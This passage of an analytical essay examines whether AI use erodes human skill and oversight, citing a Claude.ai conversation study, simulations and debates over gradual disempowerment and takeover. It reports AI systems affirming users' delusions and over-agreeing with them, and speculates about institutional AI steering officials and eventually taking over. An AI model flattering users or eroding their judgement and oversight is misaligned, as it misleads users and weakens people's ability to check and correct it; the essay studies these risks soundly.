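Chat logs avoid the problem of self-report, and they provide most of the evidence on judgement as opposed to skill. Sharma and colleagues took their 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, which correspond to the three parts of situational disempowerment:

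- **Reality distortion:** in severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** in severe cases, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- **Action distortion:** in severe cases, the user hands over many decisions and actions across different parts of life.

These ratings measure potential disempowerment, or whether a conversation could disempower the user. Whether it does depends on the user's values, which a transcript rarely reveals. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but doesn't if the treatment serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them.

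To identify actualised disempowerment, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation that the harm had occurred. For example, a user might act on a conspiracy theory the AI had endorsed, or send a message the AI had written and then regret it. Some users said "it wasn't me" about such messages.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% and actualised action distortion in 0.018%, while the researchers detected no actualised distortion of value judgements. They looked for actualised harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so these figures don't imply that most of the severe cases were actualised. The actualised figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Small percentages can still involve many people, since 0.076%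 of 100 million conversations a day would be about 76,000.

The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. When the AI distorted users' view of reality, it usually agreed too readily with what they already believed rather than inventing facts. Users often came back for more confirmation, and their beliefs became more elaborate.

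Both potential and actualised disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users, such as people in crisis. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives reported the largest gains in agency. The two studies covered different people, but together they suggest that the people who feel most helped by AI may also be among the most at risk from it.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval and change over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received higher approval than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values. A likely reason is that people can regret a message they have sent but don't notice when a belief they hold is false.

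Training directly on such ratings might make the problem worse. The researchers also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Selecting the answers this model scored highest did not much change the rate of such replies.

Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. That increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the overall rise was spread over several months. The share also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the change. Sharma and colleagues do not know the cause, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

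Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic and so had a commercial reason to find little harm. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already argued for a much larger danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they co-wrote. Claude also rated its own conversations. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels. The study's biggest gap is probably the lack of a comparison group. People also adopt false beliefs and send messages they regret on the advice of friends, and nobody knows how these users would have fared without Claude.

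### How well the evidence supports the first step

The evidence of skill loss is strongest for learners who let AI do the work for them. The two colonoscopy studies do not establish whether any skill loss among experts persists after they stop using the AI regularly. The conversation records contain cases of real harm, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's judgement had worsened.

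AI systems can prevent much of the loss in learning by giving help differently, as GPT Tutor did. It is less clear whether people would choose that kind of help. Most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' study asked directly for answers, and Claude's users rated conversations more highly when those conversations put their judgement at risk. A company that designs its chatbot around what users like in the moment may have little reason to offer help that protects learning.

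These methods cannot measure lasting or society-wide loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in the evidence. Experiments can measure whether people are forming new skills, but only in small groups. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. If two people ask AI to write a difficult letter, one because they are losing the ability and the other because they are just short of time, their transcripts could be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the same people without AI repeatedly over several years. To learn whether a society was losing the skill, they would also need to know how many people could still do the task.

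## Whether individual losses add up to collective loss of control

A society that loses a skill may or may not lose control as a result, depending on what the skill was for and whether institutions still need the people who had it. The evidence gets much thinner after the first of the five steps, and the last step rests almost entirely on argument.

### Better results, weaker checks

The second step in the argument is that AI weakens the abilities people need to check it. The skill studies offer some support: the developers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, and the Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it. People may also stop paying attention before they lose their skills. In an August 2026 position paper, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must keep approving an AI agent's actions may stop looking closely, according to EconoTimes'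 *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. They add that prolonged automation may erode the skills needed for supervision.

A loss of human control could stay hidden while AI improves. In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month, and human reviewers check the decisions. A few years later the AI makes fewer errors, but the reviewers have had less practice at catching them. If a faulty update then brings back the old error rate, the reviewers may miss errors they would once have caught.

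| | AI errors | Share reviewers catch | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| A few years later | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| After the faulty update | 500 | 60% | 200 |

Until the update, customers are better off than they were at the start because the AI has improved, which hides the reviewers' decline. Reviewers as good as the original ones would have let only 10 errors through each month, 30 fewer than the current ones do. After the update, the current reviewers let 200 errors through, when the original ones would have let through 50.

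This could still be a sensible trade-off. Compared with the original arrangement, the insurer has 10 fewer errors in a normal month and 150 more in a bad one, so it has fewer errors on average as long as faults affect fewer than one month in sixteen. That average is less reassuring if many insurers use the same AI, because their bad months would coincide and none could lend reviewers to the others.

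The insurer has become fragile, meaning it copes worse when something breaks. But it hasn't lost control, because its managers can still read the complaints, restore last month's software and retrain the reviewers. It would have lost control if they wanted to do these things and couldn't.

Fragility could still lead to a collective loss of control. The reviewers used to stop 450 errors a month and now stop 60, so a finance director might reasonably decide to cut their jobs. Most of that fall is due to the AI improving. Even reviewers who had kept all their skill would stop only 90 errors a month, and they might lose their jobs too.

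### How many capable people a society needs

The third step is that the loss spreads until too few capable people remain. The number needed depends on the task. Suppose a handful of expert auditors recheck 200 of the insurer's claims at random and catch every mistake. They would expect to find about two errors in a normal month and about ten after the faulty update, which would probably be enough to raise the alarm. Deciding all 10,000 claims without AI would take a large trained staff. A society could therefore still notice failures long after it had lost the ability to manage without AI.

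Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) builds a theory of catastrophe on this kind of weakness. Its "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could build up until they cross a critical threshold. These harms would wear down society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed caused a collapse. The conventional view is that an existential catastrophe would instead be a single, decisive event.

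The insurer's bad month follows the same pattern on a very small scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, and concludes that much of the work of addressing it would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs. The thresholds remain hypothetical, so the theory is little help in judging how close a society is to one.

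Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, more directly links people's loss of ability to their loss of control. Once highly capable AI systems help to allocate public resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions bypass it. Each time they do, they get worse at deliberating. Once that ability falls below a certain level, no institution has enough reason to pay for rebuilding it. People still vote and officials still approve budgets, but they can no longer contest what the AI recommends.

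In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below this level within 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions, along with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, delays this to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo proposes requiring people to deliberate over some major decisions, even when this is inefficient, because the capacity to deliberate fades with disuse.

The simulation can show what follows from Sahoo's assumptions about how institutions behave, but it doesn't test whether they behave that way. It also isn't mainly about deskilling. In one of Sahoo's examples, an economist who could forecast systemic risks leaves an agency that keeps interrupting the work. In another, an agency moves an analyst from prevention to emergency response. Both people may be as capable as before, but an institution can lose an ability through bad staffing even if nobody it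 employed loses any skill.

### Losing leverage with every skill intact

The fourth step is displacement, where institutions can run without people's work or consent. If the crane drivers at a port go on strike and ships can't unload without them, the port has to negotiate. If automated cranes can do the work, the strike costs the port very little, and the drivers lose their bargaining power even though they have kept all their skills.

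A driver who understands what has happened, and responds in keeping with their own values, meets none of the three conditions that Sharma and colleagues use for disempowerment in individuals. Sharma and colleagues deliberately separate this kind of empowerment from whether the world turns out as a person would like. They describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, because it narrows the range of actions people can take to influence society.

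Deskilling can also happen without any loss of leverage. Suppose the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription, and years of relying on AI have left pharmacists worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations. Patients may be less safe, but pharmacists can still halt the system by refusing to sign.

Deskilling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collective loss of control. But it could weaken the case for laws like the one for pharmacists if the public comes to see their signature as a formality.

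Sharma and colleagues expect competition from human-AI teams, which is another way personal loss of control can lead to collective loss, even without full automation. For example, a charity might have one fundraiser who writes every letter unaided and another who sends whatever an AI drafts. If the AI's letters bring in twice as much money, but exaggerate in ways that neither fundraiser would defend, other charities might copy the method. Soon most appeals would make claims that their senders don't believe, although any of them could still write an honest letter.

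For this to happen on a large scale, the teams' work would have to depart consistently from people's values and still win. Sharma and colleagues' data give only weak support for that, because the risky conversations clustered around personal matters and were rare in software development. Much of the work that companies compete over is probably more like software development than a message to a former partner. Fundraising, advertising and political campaigning may be closer to the personal cases, because they also depend on persuading people.

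At work, the evidence so far looks more like people delegating tasks to AI than being displaced by it. In April 2026, a working group at MIT reported on more than 20 companies across four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes. The researchers found no consistent pattern in how AI changed the skills jobs required.

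That is a small number of companies, and moving into supervision could strengthen or weaken workers' leverage. A supervisor who understands the whole process may be hard to replace, but supervision may also be the last task left before the company removes the job. In either case, the second step becomes more important because checking AI is a growing part of these workers' jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several broader indicators, including AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions. As EconoTimes notes, they don't specify what level of any indicator should prompt action. Without one, governments could disagree about whether the same figures show healthy adoption or a warning sign.

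### Income without work

People who lose their leverage as workers might keep it as owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it and redistribute the revenue. The essay accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, but argues that humans would still hold it.

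Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership and taxation both depend on a state willing to enforce them, which is another example of the "shifted burden". Another commenter pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, but a pensioner who loses their pension might.

Both sides expect most people to lose economic influence, and they disagree mainly about whether the wealthiest owners and heads of state would lose it too. The answer matters a great deal for whether humanity as a whole has lost control, but much less to a worker with no shares, who would lose influence on either view.

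Being needed gives people leverage, but this protection has also been imperfect. A commenter on the same essay observed that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and credited this to those governments' need for people's work. But the Khmer Rouge, who depended on forced farm labour, killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years.

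### Whether people would fight back

The last step is that people don't notice what is happening or can't reverse it. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual loss assume this too readily. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as AI weakening the economy, which weakens the state, which lets AI spread further. In Jedlička's view, they leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as workers losing their jobs, blaming AI and organising against it.

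Jedlička can cite many past cases of resistance to new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups were.

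Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. The expectation of very powerful AI might itself provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

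This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the decline proceeds in the scenarios, but it is less useful for predicting who would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. AI will also create supporters, including employees and suppliers whose incomes depend on it, who may defend it. Jedlička allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

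Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that noticing the problem wouldn't be enough. Limiting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, and companies would have an incentive to evade the limits. If people revolted, AI could help the security services contain them. Limits might also work poorly unless many countries adopted them. A cautious country might protect its workers and show others how to do the same, but it would have to compete with neighbours that had no such limits.

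In the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI, which shows that workers can notice a threat early and organise against it. But the strike could put pressure on the studios only because they still needed writers, so it isn't evidence of what would happen once studios could make programmes without them, which is the situation in the fourth step.

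Resistance may therefore work best before people can be sure that they need it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues nearly the opposite, that much of the work can wait because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of powerful AI. That is persuasive if people keep their leverage for as long as the problem lasts. If displacement removes that leverage first, people who waited would have less power to act on what they had learned.

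### Advisers that tell the truth

AI might solve the problem of people failing to notice that they are losing control. If developers learn to build AI that is truthful and serves its users, political leaders and company heads could ask it where their decisions were leading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions why a few dozen powerful people, warned that they were about to lose control, would keep competing until they did. Ordinary citizens could have AI systems representing their political interests. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

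The author also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their goals might pursue those goals better than they could. On this view, people who insist on making every decision themselves could end up with less influence over what happens.

Kulveit's main answer is that companies and governments build the most capable systems, and that an institution's AI will probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. If a government's AI serves the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, and if it serves the president personally, a republic starts to become a dictatorship. Kulveit also argues that by the time institutions build such advisers, years of using weaker AI will already have changed what the institutions want from them.

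Kulveit illustrates how formal power can become empty with the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's forces fought Charles I and executed him, and later monarchs gave up powers partly because they knew what had happened to others. The history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of power. That weakens the analogy, but it leaves open whom an AI adviser would serve.

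Good advice can also go unused. Another reply to the essay pointed out that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Some leaders might understand the warning and accept the outcome anyway, for example in exchange for a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Others might feel forced to make the same choice to keep up.

The essay also tries to make the best case against its own position. Companies might stop offering truthful AI on certain subjects because the answers made them look bad, and customers might prefer AI that flattered them. Claude's users did give above-average ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk, which fits this worry. Its author found the argument more convincing than expected, but still doubted that the risk was large, because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers,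 and that honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't.

When people lose the ability to judge an AI's answers for themselves, AI companies have less reason to make those answers true. If honesty depends on checking, this is probably the most important effect of deskilling on society as a whole.
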